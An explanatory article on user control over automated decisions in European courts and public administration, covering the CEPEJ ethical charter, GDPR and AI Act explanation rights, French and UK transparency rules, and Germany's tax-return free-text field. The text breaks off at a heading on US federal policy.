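# User control over automated decisions in courts and public services

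## What does the principle of user control say, and whom does it protect?

Courts and public agencies use software to search case law, sort incoming files, estimate risks, calculate payments and, in some settings, issue decisions that no official has looked at. User control is the principle that the people who work with these systems, and the people whose cases they process, should know what the software is doing and keep a say in what happens as a result. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ) adopted an official wording of the principle for European courts in December 2018. It is the last of five principles in the CEPEJ's *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems*, which calls it "under user control".

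### A charter without legal force

The CEPEJ belongs to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. All the Council's members have signed the European Convention on Human Rights. Its Committee of Ministers created the commission at the end of 2002, on the initiative of justice ministers who had met in London two years earlier (Oberto, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial Activities*). Giacomo Oberto presides over the CEPEJ's working group on judicial time management. The commission brings together experts from the member states (47 when the Council announced the charter) to improve the quality and efficiency of courts and raise users' confidence in them.

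The five principles are respect for fundamental rights; non-discrimination; quality and security of data and models; transparency, impartiality and fairness, with outside audits; and user control. The CEPEJ (2018) named the intended readers in a presentation note of 4 December 2018. They are companies that sell legal technology, public bodies that design or deploy AI tools, the officials who regulate and audit them, and legal professionals.

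Nobody has a legal duty to follow the charter, which Oberto classes as soft law. The CEPEJ calls it "desirable" that companies and public bodies review their practice regularly, give reasons where they have not implemented a principle, and attach a plan for doing so. It also supplies a one-page checklist on which an organisation ticks how far it has integrated each principle, but says the result is purely informative and no substitute for certification. A litigant could not win a case by showing a breach of the charter alone, and would have to rely on the binding rules it restates, chiefly the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the Convention and data protection law.

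Soft law can still shape rules that other bodies write. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, drew partly on the CEPEJ's charter for its December 2025 rules on AI in the administrative courts, the *Charte d'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle au sein de la juridiction administrative*. The CEPEJ charter concerns the processing of judicial decisions and data, so a tax office, or a benefits agency that scores claimants, falls outside it until a dispute reaches a court or a dispute-resolution platform. The fifth principle is a useful standard of comparison for these bodies, but their enforceable duties come from other sources.

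### The wording of the fifth principle

According to the principle's heading, those who build and deploy AI tools should "preclude a prescriptive approach". Users should be "informed actors" who decide for themselves. The four paragraphs under the heading begin with a general statement that AI tools must increase users' autonomy and not restrict it.

Under the next paragraph, professionals in the justice system should be able, at any moment, to go back to the judicial decisions and data behind a result. They should also remain free not to follow that result, "in the light of the specific features of that particular case". In the presentation note, the CEPEJ applies this to the judge in particular.

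The principle also protects the person with a case. This user must be told, in clear and understandable language, whether the solution an AI tool offers is binding, what the other options are, and that he or she has a right to legal advice and access to a court. If AI has processed the case before or during the judicial process, the user must be clearly told and must "have the right to object", so that a court within the meaning of Article 6 can hear the case directly. Article 6 guarantees a fair and public hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal.

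The CEPEJ's presentation note leaves out both the right to object, which is the strongest entitlement in the principle, and the duty to disclose prior processing. Readers who know the principle only from the note, or from the one-line version in later documents, would think it only requires informing people and leaving judges free.

It is unclear how far the right to object extends. Its stated purpose is to let a court hear the case directly. This fits a litigant whom an online platform has steered towards an automated settlement, who can object and have a judge hear the dispute from the start. It fits less well where a judge is already hearing the case in person and consults a risk score along the way. The CEPEJ does not say whether an objection would then oblige the judge to disregard the score. The words "during a judicial process" suggest that it might, but the stated purpose suggests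 otherwise.

The last paragraph of the principle calls for computer literacy programmes for users and debates involving justice professionals whenever a court system introduces AI.

### What "prescriptive" means here

The phrase "preclude a prescriptive approach" is hard to understand without the study that accompanies the charter. Xavier Ronsin, first president of the Court of Appeal of Rennes, and Vasileios Lampos, a computer scientist at University College London, prepared the study with several other experts. They had in mind software that companies were marketing as "predictive justice". This software analyses large numbers of past judgments and estimates, for instance, how much compensation a court will award for a given injury.

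Such an estimate does not bind a judge, but its effect might become "almost prescriptive", as the CEPEJ puts it in the introduction to the study. A judge who sees the average that other courts have awarded may stay close to it unless there is a strong reason not to, and other judges may do the same. The software would then calculate its next average from judgments that the previous one had influenced, and over time the figure would mostly reflect its own earlier values. Ronsin and Lampos call this a performative effect. In the long run, a statistical calculation would replace case-by-case reasoning, although no legislature had chosen the figure and no higher court had approved it.

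The study's remedy is to keep the tool's purpose descriptive. The CEPEJ accepts indicative scales for matters such as severance pay or bodily injury, provided they give information about "a state of affairs". It rejects what it calls a quantity-based norm, where a system presents each judge with the mass of other judges' decisions and treats them as a limit on future choices. The same scale can describe or prescribe, depending on what happens to a judge who departs from it. According to the study, a judge who decides against an algorithm's prediction takes on more personal responsibility, and judges who face re-election or disciplinary liability may be reluctant to do so. Where judicial independence is weak, the executive might watch for judges who depart from the norm.

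An experiment in France shows why the principle lets users go back to the underlying data. In spring 2017 the courts of appeal in Rennes and Douai tested a product of this kind on various appeals. The courts, the justice ministry and the company discussed the results and found that the version on trial added nothing of value to the judges' work. Some results were aberrant because the software had treated words that merely occurred in a judgment as considerations that had decided it. A judge who saw only the resulting figure could not have noticed this error.

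Ronsin and Lampos sketch a design that would make such mistakes visible. The software would display the terms behind its assessment and the weight of each, and the user could exclude a false correlation or select other terms and see the result. Ronsin and Lampos call the idea bold and say that judges, lawyers and universities would have to test whether it is feasible.

### One word, two kinds of user

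In the English text, "user" covers both professional users and affected persons. Professional users are the judges, caseworkers and other officials who work with a system's output, while affected persons are the litigants, claimants, taxpayers and other members of the public whose cases it helps decide. The paragraph on reviewing data and departing from results is about professional users. The sentences on legal advice, access to a court and objecting are about affected persons, as the words "his/her case" make clear.

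French distinguishes the *utilisateur*, a person who operates a tool, from the *usager*, usually a member of the public who uses a public service. In the French translation of the principle that the Council of Europe uses, the title refers to control by the *utilisateur*, while the explanation refers to informed choice by the *usager*. Brazil's National Council of Justice made the distinction explicit in a draft resolution on AI in the courts, which referred to safe solutions for "internal and external users" (CNJ, 2025).

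The ambiguity matters in practice because a system can give one group control and the other none. The charter's study describes COMPAS, a commercial program that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It calculates a score from 1 to 10 based on 137 questions, which are answered by the defendant or filled in by staff from criminal records. The judge treats the score as one factor among several and may disregard it, so the professional user formally has control. The defendant had much less, because the company treated the workings of the program as a trade secret. Ronsin and Lampos conclude that in criminal trials the party concerned should be able to see and challenge an algorithm's scientific validity, the weight it gives to each element and any wrong conclusions it reaches, before the judge relies on it. This would give the party far more control than the fifth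 principle does, since that principle lets only professionals inspect the data.

Conversely, a litigant can have a good deal of control over the outcome even when no professional user is involved. For example, an online platform might propose settlements automatically but let the litigant refuse and go to court.

A judge's freedom to depart from the output protects the litigant only if the judge uses it, and only if the judge's reasons happen to be the ones the litigant would have raised. A litigant who does not know that a score exists cannot raise any concerns about it.

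### How much the system decides

The requirements of user control also depend on how much of the decision the software takes over. A decision is fully automated if it takes effect without meaningful human involvement, that is, without review by a person who has the authority, information, competence and time to reach a different result. In decision support, a system scores, sorts, summarises or recommends, and an official formally decides. If the official signs whatever appears on the screen, that involvement is not meaningful, so a system labelled as decision support can in practice produce fully automated decisions.

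This difference determines what affected people need to know. The CEPEJ wants people who enter an online dispute-resolution platform to be told clearly whether the process is fully automated or involves a mediator or arbitrator. It also warns against calling a service an "online court" if it is not a court, since people who believe a judge has already ruled are unlikely to look for one. It says state courts should always be able to review the outcome, especially where the litigant agreed to full automation.

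Official inventories do not always separate software that helps with a decision from software that makes one. When Oberto wrote, the CEPEJ's resource centre had identified 92 AI systems in the judicial field in the member states. Its category "decision support and decision-making" included 14 systems for judges, 9 for courts as organisations and 1 for prosecutors. Because the category combines both kinds of software, we cannot tell from the count how many of these systems leave the decision to a person.

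Software that prioritizes or allocates cases can determine how soon a judge sees a file, even though it doesn't decide the merits, and the affected person may never learn that it was used. Twenty-six entries in the same count fall under triage, allocation and workflow, though some systems are probably listed twice, once for judges and once for courts.

### Three things a person might control

Control over an automated decision may mean control over whether the system is used on the case, what it takes into account, or whether its result stands. A claimant who may only correct a wrong income figure has control over what the system takes into account, but not over its use or its result. A taxpayer who may opt out and have an official handle the file instead has control over whether the system is used, but perhaps none over the result. The fifth principle does not cover all three kinds of control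 equally, and it does not treat the two kinds of user equally.

| Object of control | Professional user | Affected person |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the system is used | No specific entitlement, only the general call for autonomy and for debate when systems are introduced | Notice of prior AI processing and a right to object |
| What the system takes into account | Access to the decisions and data behind a result | Nothing in the principle itself; the accompanying study calls for access and challenge in criminal trials |
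| Whether the result stands | Freedom to depart from it in view of the particular case | Access to a court, with legal advice |

The principle thus protects judges most clearly at the end of the process and litigants at the beginning. It does not expressly give judges the right to refuse to use a system their court has bought.

No system design can give users control over the result beyond what the law allows. Suppose a statute fixes a child allowance at a set sum per child. A caseworker who thinks the sum too low cannot award more, and the claimant cannot choose a different amount. Both can show that the system counted one child instead of two, that it applied last year's rate, or that a stepchild qualifies under the statute. Control over the result here means the power to obtain the result that the law prescribes. Where the law leaves a range, as it often does with compensation for injury,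 a judge can settle on another figure for reasons found in the case. Under the charter, this freedom is tied to the features of the case and does not extend to personal preference. An override, a professional user's departure from the system's output, needs a legal ground as much as the output does.

Legislation can also remove the choice at the start. As the CEPEJ study explains in a footnote, the Council of Europe's modernised data protection convention gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and rests solely on automatic processing, without anyone taking their views into account. The right does not apply if a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. According to the convention's explanatory report, quoted in the same footnote, a person should normally be able to contest inaccurate data, a profile that does not fit their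 situation, or other factors that bear on the outcome, and this matters particularly when a social benefit is refused solely on the basis of software. The charter's right to object has no exception for statutes, but the charter is not binding and cannot override them. In mass administration, then, the forms of control most likely to remain are control over what the system takes into account and contestation, meaning the affected person's challenge to a decision through internal review, appeal or court action.

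### From principle to questionnaire

In December 2023, five years after the charter, the CEPEJ adopted a form for applying it. The CEPEJ's *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2023) contains 29 questions and a list of 14 risks. The revised version of June 2025, the CEPEJ's *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2025), has the same number of each. People who buy software licences for judicial bodies and managers who supervise software development fill in the form, and a supplier may complete it as part of a bid. The CEPEJ recommends that a supervisory group then discuss the answers, but it gives litigants no part in the assessment.

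Questions 25 to 29 make up the part on user control:

- Question 25 is whether the user receives a clear indication that an AI system is in use.
- Question 26 is whether the system is likely to give erroneous or misleading results. The measures on offer are recommendations to users, explanations of the results, or something else that the assessor can name.
- Question 27 concerns accessible documentation, such as a list of frequent questions, a video tutorial or a detailed guide.
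- Questions 28 and 29 concern training and awareness materials, and whether anyone has developed training for this particular system.

These questions cover only the half of the principle about informed actors. An assessor can complete this part without recording whether a judge can open the data behind a result, depart from that result, or enter a different one. The word "user" also remains ambiguous. A court could truthfully answer yes to question 25 because its judges see a notice on their screens, even if the parties see none.

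For the most serious failings, such as a system without a clearly defined purpose or training data that isn't protected against alteration, the assessor reads in the form "you should reconsider deploying this AI system". In the part on user control, a bad answer leads at most to an instruction to supply the missing notice, documentation or training.

Question 8, on whether a human alternative to the system is available, comes closest to actual choice. If there is one, the assessor states whether the user has to opt out of the AI system to reach it, and whether any measures make opting out easier. The question is listed under respect for fundamental rights, although the CEPEJ itself lists "forced use of AI" as a risk to user control and traces it to an opt-out that is "either non-existent or difficult to access". No other question could detect that risk. There is a case for the placement,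 because access to a judge is a fundamental right and an assessor who completes the whole form will see the question anyway. But an assessor who answers that no human alternative exists gets no warning to reconsider. The question also does not apply to triage and allocation systems, where affected people are least likely to notice the software.

Question 9, on systems that cannot systematically give legal grounds for their output, also shows the gap. If such a system is meant to make decisions, the assessor should reconsider deploying it. If it is meant to help judges decide, the assessor should check that judges have had a clear explanation of this limitation, and should pay particular attention to the principle of user control. The questions on that principle, 25 to 29, cover documentation and training.

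The drafters state in the introduction that a human should make the final decision, and under the risk of AI replacing access to a judge they mention judges who are encouraged not to question a result. The Council of Europe's later guidelines on generative AI for courts likewise treat outputs as never binding. In the questionnaire, however, human authority is assumed, and the assessor does not have to verify it. Oberto describes the tool more generously, as a check that users "retain control over the decision-making process" and can override or intervene in AI-driven decisions. That fairly describes what the fifth principle would require of a system used by judges, but none of the 29 questions in the revised form would establish it.

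## What must a public body tell people about an automated decision?

The CEPEJ charter gives litigants a right to object to AI processing, but people cannot object to processing they don't know about. They also need to see a figure to correct it, and to know the deadline to appeal in time. An affected person needs four layers of information.

| Layer | What the person learns | Choice it makes possible |
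|---|---|---|
| Use | An automated system handled the case | Whether to ask more, or to opt out where the law allows it |
| Role | Whether the system decided, recommended or only sorted files, and what an official did | Whether to ask for a human decision |
| Reasons | Which data and rules led to this result for this person | Whether to correct a fact, dispute how the rule was applied, or accept the result |
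| Next steps | Routes of review and appeal, deadlines, useful evidence, sources of help | Which route to take, and when |

One layer cannot replace another. A claimant who knows the reasons may still lose a case she could have won because she doesn't know the deadline, and if she knows only the deadline, she has to appeal without knowing what to challenge. How useful each layer is also depends on what went wrong. To correct a wrong income figure, a claimant needs the reasons and the next steps, but hardly needs to know that a computer was involved. Knowing that software was used matters more when it makes the same mistake in thousands of cases, because advisers can then connect complaints that look unrelated.

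A notice that an automated system was used is the easiest layer of disclosure for public bodies to provide, but the least useful on its own. *AI and the UK Public Sector* (2026), written by Richard Mackenzie-Gray Scott for the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, argues that telling people an AI system has processed them does little to relieve any burden this caused, especially if the notice only points them to more information they cannot act on. Mackenzie-Gray Scott accepts that such measures can be part of regulation but doesn't think they should be its main instrument.

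### The right to reasons: *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public authorities, as well as companies, to give reasons for decisions based solely on automated processing. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to such a decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month, is the leading decision of the Court of Justice of the European Union on what that phrase means.

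A mobile operator refused a contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret exempted it from saying more. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled in CK's favour. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and she could not work out from this how it had reached her score.

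The ruling became final, but CK still got no explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided the company had already done enough, although it had supplied nothing new since the judgment. CK challenged this before the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to say what the company should disclose. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer.

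The Vienna court wanted a check because the information CK had received showed that she had very good credit, while the actual profiling had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation. It reasoned that people must understand the reasons for an automated decision to properly exercise their GDPR rights to express their point of view on it and contest it. The explanation must therefore cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the specific result. A general account of how scoring usually works would not be enough. The Court added that if the profile behind the refusal differed from the one CK had received, the company had to explain the difference.

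However complex its system is, the organisation must let the person understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. For profiling of this kind, the Court said, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

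A counterfactual explanation tells a person what change would have led to a different decision. Suppose an agency refuses an applicant whose recorded income is €1,400 and tells her that she would have qualified with €1,550. She can check whether €1,400 is correct, and she knows how far she is from the limit. She still does not know whether the limit is lawful, or whether some other change, such as paying off a debt, would also have helped. The agency chooses which change to mention, so it can pick one that is true but useless to her, for example that she would have qualified if she were ten years older. That answer would still reveal that age counted, which might support a discrimination claim.

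The Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. It noted that people can check their personal data under the general right of access in the same article. If an organisation believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access that would compromise a business or trade secret of the organisation or a third party. The Court held that a member state cannot fix the result of this balancing in advance.

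An organisation therefore no longer makes the final decision about what it can keep secret. A public body that buys software cannot refuse to explain a decision solely because the supplier claims a trade secret. However, the procedure would be too slow for most people who need a housing benefit. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the one in Luxembourg, and the case then still had to go back to Vienna.

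The Court's reasoning also applies a little less directly to public bodies than to companies. The Court relied on the rights in Article 22(3) to express a point of view on a decision and to contest it. Those rights cover decisions based on contract or consent, whereas a public body often decides under a statute, which must contain its own suitable safeguards. The right to an explanation still applies, but what a claimant can do with it depends more on national law.

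### When an official makes the decision

The GDPR right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerns fully automated decisions, but much public-sector software only helps people make decisions. The EU AI Act covers some of this software. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, including some in essential services, migration and the administration of justice. The Act calls an organisation that uses AI in these ways a deployer.

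Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to an Annex III system that makes, or helps make, decisions about them (European Commission, *Article 26*, AI Act information site). The duty therefore applies when a caseworker consults such a system's score before deciding. Article 26(11) requires only a notice of use and sets no form or timing for it. A recital adds that deployers should also describe the system's purpose and the type of decision, and mention the right to an explanation, but recitals only guide interpretation. A separate directive governs what the police must disclose about law enforcement systems.

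The right to an explanation is in Article 86. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This covers the role layer expressly and part of the reasons. Several conditions apply:

- The deployer must have taken the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and systems for critical infrastructure do not count.
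- The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person must consider that it has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- EU or national law may provide exceptions, and the right applies only where EU law does not already grant it elsewhere.

The third condition favours the affected person because their own view of the impact counts. Because of the last condition, some lawyers expect little from the article. A contribution published by the research programme AlgoSoc argues that the article may remain secondary to the GDPR right and that its restriction to high-risk systems limits its practical effect. This argument is persuasive for fully automated decisions, where *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* already gives people more. It is less persuasive for decision support, where a claimant may have no comparable GDPR right and,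 without the article, the official's signature would hide the software's contribution.

How much people gain will depend on what counts as "main elements". An agency might say only that it considered income, household and residence. The European consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. On that reading, the agency would also have to give the figures it used and say which counted against the claimant.

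The notice duty will not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. However, the postponement clause quoted in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not mention the chapter containing Article 86.

### France: a notice on the decision and an explanation on request

French administrative law covers any individual decision that an authority takes on the basis of algorithmic processing, not only decisions that involve high-risk AI. This includes decisions based on a simple calculation and decisions that an official completes by hand. The rules, set out in the Code of Relations between the Public and the Administration, work in two steps.

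The decision must carry an explicit notice stating the purpose of the processing, the person's right to obtain its rules and main characteristics, and how to request them and, if necessary, turn to the commission on access to administrative documents. On request, the authority must provide, in intelligible form, how far and in what way the algorithm contributed to the decision; the data and their sources; the parameters and, where appropriate, their weighting, as applied to the person's situation; and the operations that the processing carried out. Legally protected secrets limit this duty.

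A French claimant can therefore get more detail about the algorithm's role and the reasons for the decision than Article 86 expressly requires, but has to ask for it. Someone who overlooks the notice that an algorithm was used, or doesn't see why its rules matter to them, gets no further explanation. Giving details only on request keeps letters short and suits an authority that issues millions of routine decisions that few people question.

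Under French data protection law, a fully automated administrative decision is void if it lacks the required notice. The same provision does not impose that penalty where an official took part, so an authority that uses decision support has less to lose by leaving the notice out. An older, effective rule covers information about appeals. An authority can generally hold a claimant to the deadline for going to court only if the notification of the decision stated the deadline and the route of appeal, so an authority that omits this information risks a late challenge.

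On 12 June 2018, the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, upheld a law extending the use of fully automated administrative decisions. It relied on the law's safeguards and drew two limits from them. Under one of them, an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without harming certain protected interests, such as national defence or public security. The authority may keep such secrets but must then give up full automation, whereas the Luxembourg court lets a judge balance secrecy against explanation.

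The other limit concerns self-learning systems. An authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise the rules it applies without the control and validation of the body responsible for it. The Council reasoned that the authority must be able to explain to the person, in detail and in intelligible form, how the processing worked in their case. An agency could still use machine learning if it trained a model on past files, fixed its rules, and tested and approved it before use. It could not let the model keep adjusting itself on live cases and issue refusals under rules that no official had approved.

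Parliament exempted universities from these duties when they use algorithms to help rank applicants on Parcoursup, the national admissions platform. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council accepted the exemption, on condition that after each admissions round every institution publish its criteria and state how far it used algorithms.

### Public records of algorithms in the United Kingdom

Britain has put much of its effort into a public register. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), first published in November 2021, is a template public bodies use to describe an algorithmic tool, its purpose and its effect on decisions. The records appear on GOV.UK, the government's website.

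The scheme produced very few records while it was voluntary. The government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported a total of 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous twelve months. *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, reported 125 by April 2026. GOV.UK's index page, *Document type*, lists 155.

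The government also promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record of every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March 2025, and it did. The promise did not cover public bodies attached to departments, or tools that departments had overlooked or acquired later. Outside central government, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages organisations to use the standard. The number of published records therefore cannot show what share of the tools in use have one.

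The register, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, includes a risk assessment of advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and an automatic evaluation of applications for adult learners' loans. It also includes a mortgage calculator, a tide prediction tool and a synthetic voice for training videos. A simple count of entries weights all five equally, although only the first two could cost somebody money they need.

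The main weakness for an affected person is that a record describes a tool and not a case. A claimant may read that the benefits department assesses advance payments for fraud risk without learning whether it assessed hers, what the result was or whether this delayed her money. She would also have to think of looking for the record. In research for the scheme, described by the Open Government Partnership, members of the public welcomed the records but said they might not seek them out, and thought specialists should be able to scrutinise them on their behalf. Gavin Freeguard of the campaign group Connected by Data similarly argues that civil society organisations can use the records to find out where tools support decisions and then tell the public.

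This is a reasonable division of labour if the specialists can see the important systems. In early 2025, somebody asked the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Universal Credit, for a list of the AI tools it planned to put on the register. According to the ICO, the information regulator, the department confirmed that it had the list but withheld it under the exemption for information intended for future publication. The department's plan to publish under the transparency scheme was thus its reason for withholding the list in the meantime. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, as saying that the department's use of algorithms against fraud shows why departments must be open about machine learning if they want public confidence.

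Other critics doubt that a register is enough. The legal charity Public Law Project finds that people cannot scrutinise or challenge decisions affecting their rights because current ways of finding information are inadequate. In its report of 14 September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concludes that people often do not know that AI is being used in ways that affect them, and calls for an AI bill and a new regulator. The government had two months to respond, but the deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

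The Government Digital Service notes in *Working in the open* that in March 2026 it examined how well the records increase public understanding of algorithmic tools and trust in them. But people can understand and trust a tool without being able to contest its decisions. For example, a record could reassure people about a tool that had miscalculated their entitlement.

### Do explanations help people find mistakes?

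Experiments give some grounds for this worry. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked participants to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Some could see how the model weighed each feature, while others saw only its inputs and its prediction. Across several experiments with 3,800 people, those who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had overloaded them.

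An explanation can also win trust without containing any information. Eiband and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, gave people using a nutrition app a real explanation, an empty one or none at all. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. The study had only 30 participants, so this is weak evidence, but official letters often contain similarly empty sentences, such as "our system assessed your application against the relevant criteria".

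In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita et al., 2023), 267 participants judged loan decisions that came with different combinations of explanation, human oversight and opportunity to contest. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a way to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight changed these perceptions. They measured how fair the process seemed and did not test whether anyone would have caught an error.

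Benefit claimants know their own wages, rent and children, whereas participants in the apartment study knew only what the screen told them about the flats. Claimants are therefore well placed to notice a wrong fact about themselves, though not to judge whether a model weighs its factors sensibly. The experiments suggest that a letter should show the facts the system used so that the reader can check them against what she knows, and that the agency should provide the full workings on request. No study described here tested that design on real claimants, so an agency adopting it should measure whether people find planted errors as well as whether they like the letter.

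### A refusal letter, rewritten

Suppose a single mother applies for a housing allowance and receives this reply:

> We have refused your application for housing allowance. You do not meet the eligibility criteria. Our decision complies with the applicable regulations.

She cannot tell whether the problem is her income, her tenancy or her residence status, or whether anybody read the form. With all four layers, an agency in this invented case could write:

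> We have refused your application for housing allowance from 1 June because your recorded income is above the limit. A computer program made this decision using your application and the wages your employer reported to the tax office. No member of staff looked at your case. For one adult with one child, the limit since 1 January is an average of €1,900 a month over three months (Housing Allowance Act, section 12). The program counted €1,700 for March, €1,700 for April and €2,780 for May, an average of €2,060, which is €160 above the limit. Back pay from an earlier year does not count, but your employer's report does not show it separately. If any of these figures is wrong or includes such back pay, please send us the payslip. You can ask for a review until 15 July, by post, by phone or at any of our offices. A member of staff with the power to change the decision will look at your case again.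 If you still disagree, you can appeal to the social tribunal free of charge within one month of the review decision. The advice centre named below can help you. You can also ask us for all the data and rules the program used.

The second paragraph covers the program's use and role, the next two give the reasons, and the last sets out the next steps. If the May wages include €1,080 of back pay, her average falls to €1,700 and she meets the limit. She could not have learned this from the original letter, and an adviser would have had to request the file first. The program had applied the right rule, but the wage figure needed a correction that only she could supply.

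The letter's paragraph on who or what made the decision has to match the facts. If a caseworker checked the wages and made the decision, the letter should say so and specify what they checked. It should not mention an official who only pressed a button to send a batch of refusals.

Reasons are harder to write when a statistical model has produced a risk score and there is no legal threshold to quote. The agency can still name the recorded facts that counted most and, following *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, tell the person how different those facts would have had to be to change the result. If the agency used the score only to select the claim for a check, the letter should say so and give the official's own reasons for the refusal, because a high score does not show that a claimant fails any condition of the benefit.

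The reference to the statute and the date of the limit help people find another kind of error. If the program had used last year's limit, the result could be wrong even if every figure about the claimant was correct. Most recipients would not notice, but an adviser who sees several such letters could compare the limit with the law and raise the mistake on behalf of everyone it affects.

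## Can people refuse automated handling by a public service?

A customer who dislikes a bank's automated credit check can try another bank, but a claimant who dislikes how a benefits agency processes claims has no other agency to go to, and she may need the money before her rent is due. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), AI systems make decisions that can affect tens of millions of low-income Americans, on matters such as food assistance, Medicaid and disability payments.

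In administration, whether a person can refuse automated handling mostly depends on what the legislature or the agency has built into the procedure. Asking claimants to consent does not ensure that they can refuse, because Recital 43 of the GDPR treats consent given to a public authority as unlikely to be free, given the imbalance between the two sides. The GDPR also gives people a right to avoid solely automated decisions, but statutes can make exceptions to it, as they can under the Council of Europe's convention. For courts, there is some support for a right to refuse, at least in soft law. A CEPEJ study on certifying judicial AI would give defendants an opt-out, according to Radu's *Best practices in promoting the use of AI applications*.

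### Four ways to reach a person

Under an opt-in, an official handles the case unless the person asks for the automated route. An opt-out reverses the default, so software handles the case if the person does nothing. The difference matters most for people who don't read or understand the notice.

Some agencies keep a counter, a telephone line or a paper form open to everyone, so nobody has to opt out of automated handling to use them. This helps people who could not have found an opt-out on a website. But a claim made on paper is still decided automatically if a clerk types it into the program that decides online claims.

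An agency can also assign applications to software or staff based on their content. A claimant who reports something the software cannot assess, such as an informal tenancy, then gets an official whether or not she asked for one. This directs staff time to the cases the software is most likely to get wrong. It does not help a person with an ordinary case who does not want a computer to decide it.

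### The free-text field in German tax returns

German tax law uses this last method. Under section 155(4) of the tax code, reproduced in Haufe's *Abgabenordnung § 155 Steuerfestsetzung*, tax offices may assess a tax, or correct or withdraw an assessment, solely by automated means, using the information they hold and what the taxpayer has declared. They may do this only if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, and an entry in a designated field of the return counts as a reason.

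Section 150(7) requires the authorities to provide the free-text field wherever a return could lead to a fully automated assessment. Taxpayers can use it for information that they think needs an official's attention. The legislature passed the reform in July 2016, and the field has been part of the main income tax and VAT forms since the 2017 tax year, as Zumwinkel, Lattmann and Freys (2025) explain in *Steuerfalle Freitextfeld*, written for the accounting firm PwC.

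Suppose a violin teacher deducts the cost of a practice room based on an interpretation of the law that the tax authorities reject. If she only enters the deduction on the ordinary line of the form, the software receives just an amount. If she explains her interpretation in the free-text field, the return goes to an official. The official may still refuse the deduction, and she can then challenge the assessment like any other taxpayer.

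The form has a question about additional or differing facts, but none about whether the taxpayer would prefer a person. A taxpayer who wrote only "please have an official check this" would give the office no fact to examine. Section 150(7) refers to information, so it is less clear that such a request would be enough.

Leaving the field blank can also be risky. Zumwinkel and colleagues write that if a taxpayer can see that automated processing would produce a wrong assessment without further explanation, she has a duty to provide one. She may do so in a covering letter, but they advise her to use the field or at least mention the letter there. Otherwise the return may count as incomplete, with possible tax or even criminal consequences. The field therefore protects the tax office as well as the taxpayer, because the office can say that she had an opportunity to explain.

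An official may review her return only briefly. Hanno Kube, a professor of tax law at Heidelberg, noted that officials often have less than 20 minutes to check an employee's return (Kube, 2021, in *Steuer 4.0*). In that time an official can read a paragraph about a practice room but can hardly work through a complicated tax year. The code does not require tax offices to publish how many taxpayers use the field or how often an entry changes the assessment, and both figures would be needed to judge how well the field works.

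Kube also points to parallel rules on full automation in general administrative law and social law. The social law rule, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, likewise allows full automation only if there is no reason for an official to step in. It also requires the agency to consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated procedure would have missed. But it does not require the form to include a field for these facts, so a benefit claimant depends more than a taxpayer on how the agency designs its form.

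### US federal policy: a requirement that lasted four months

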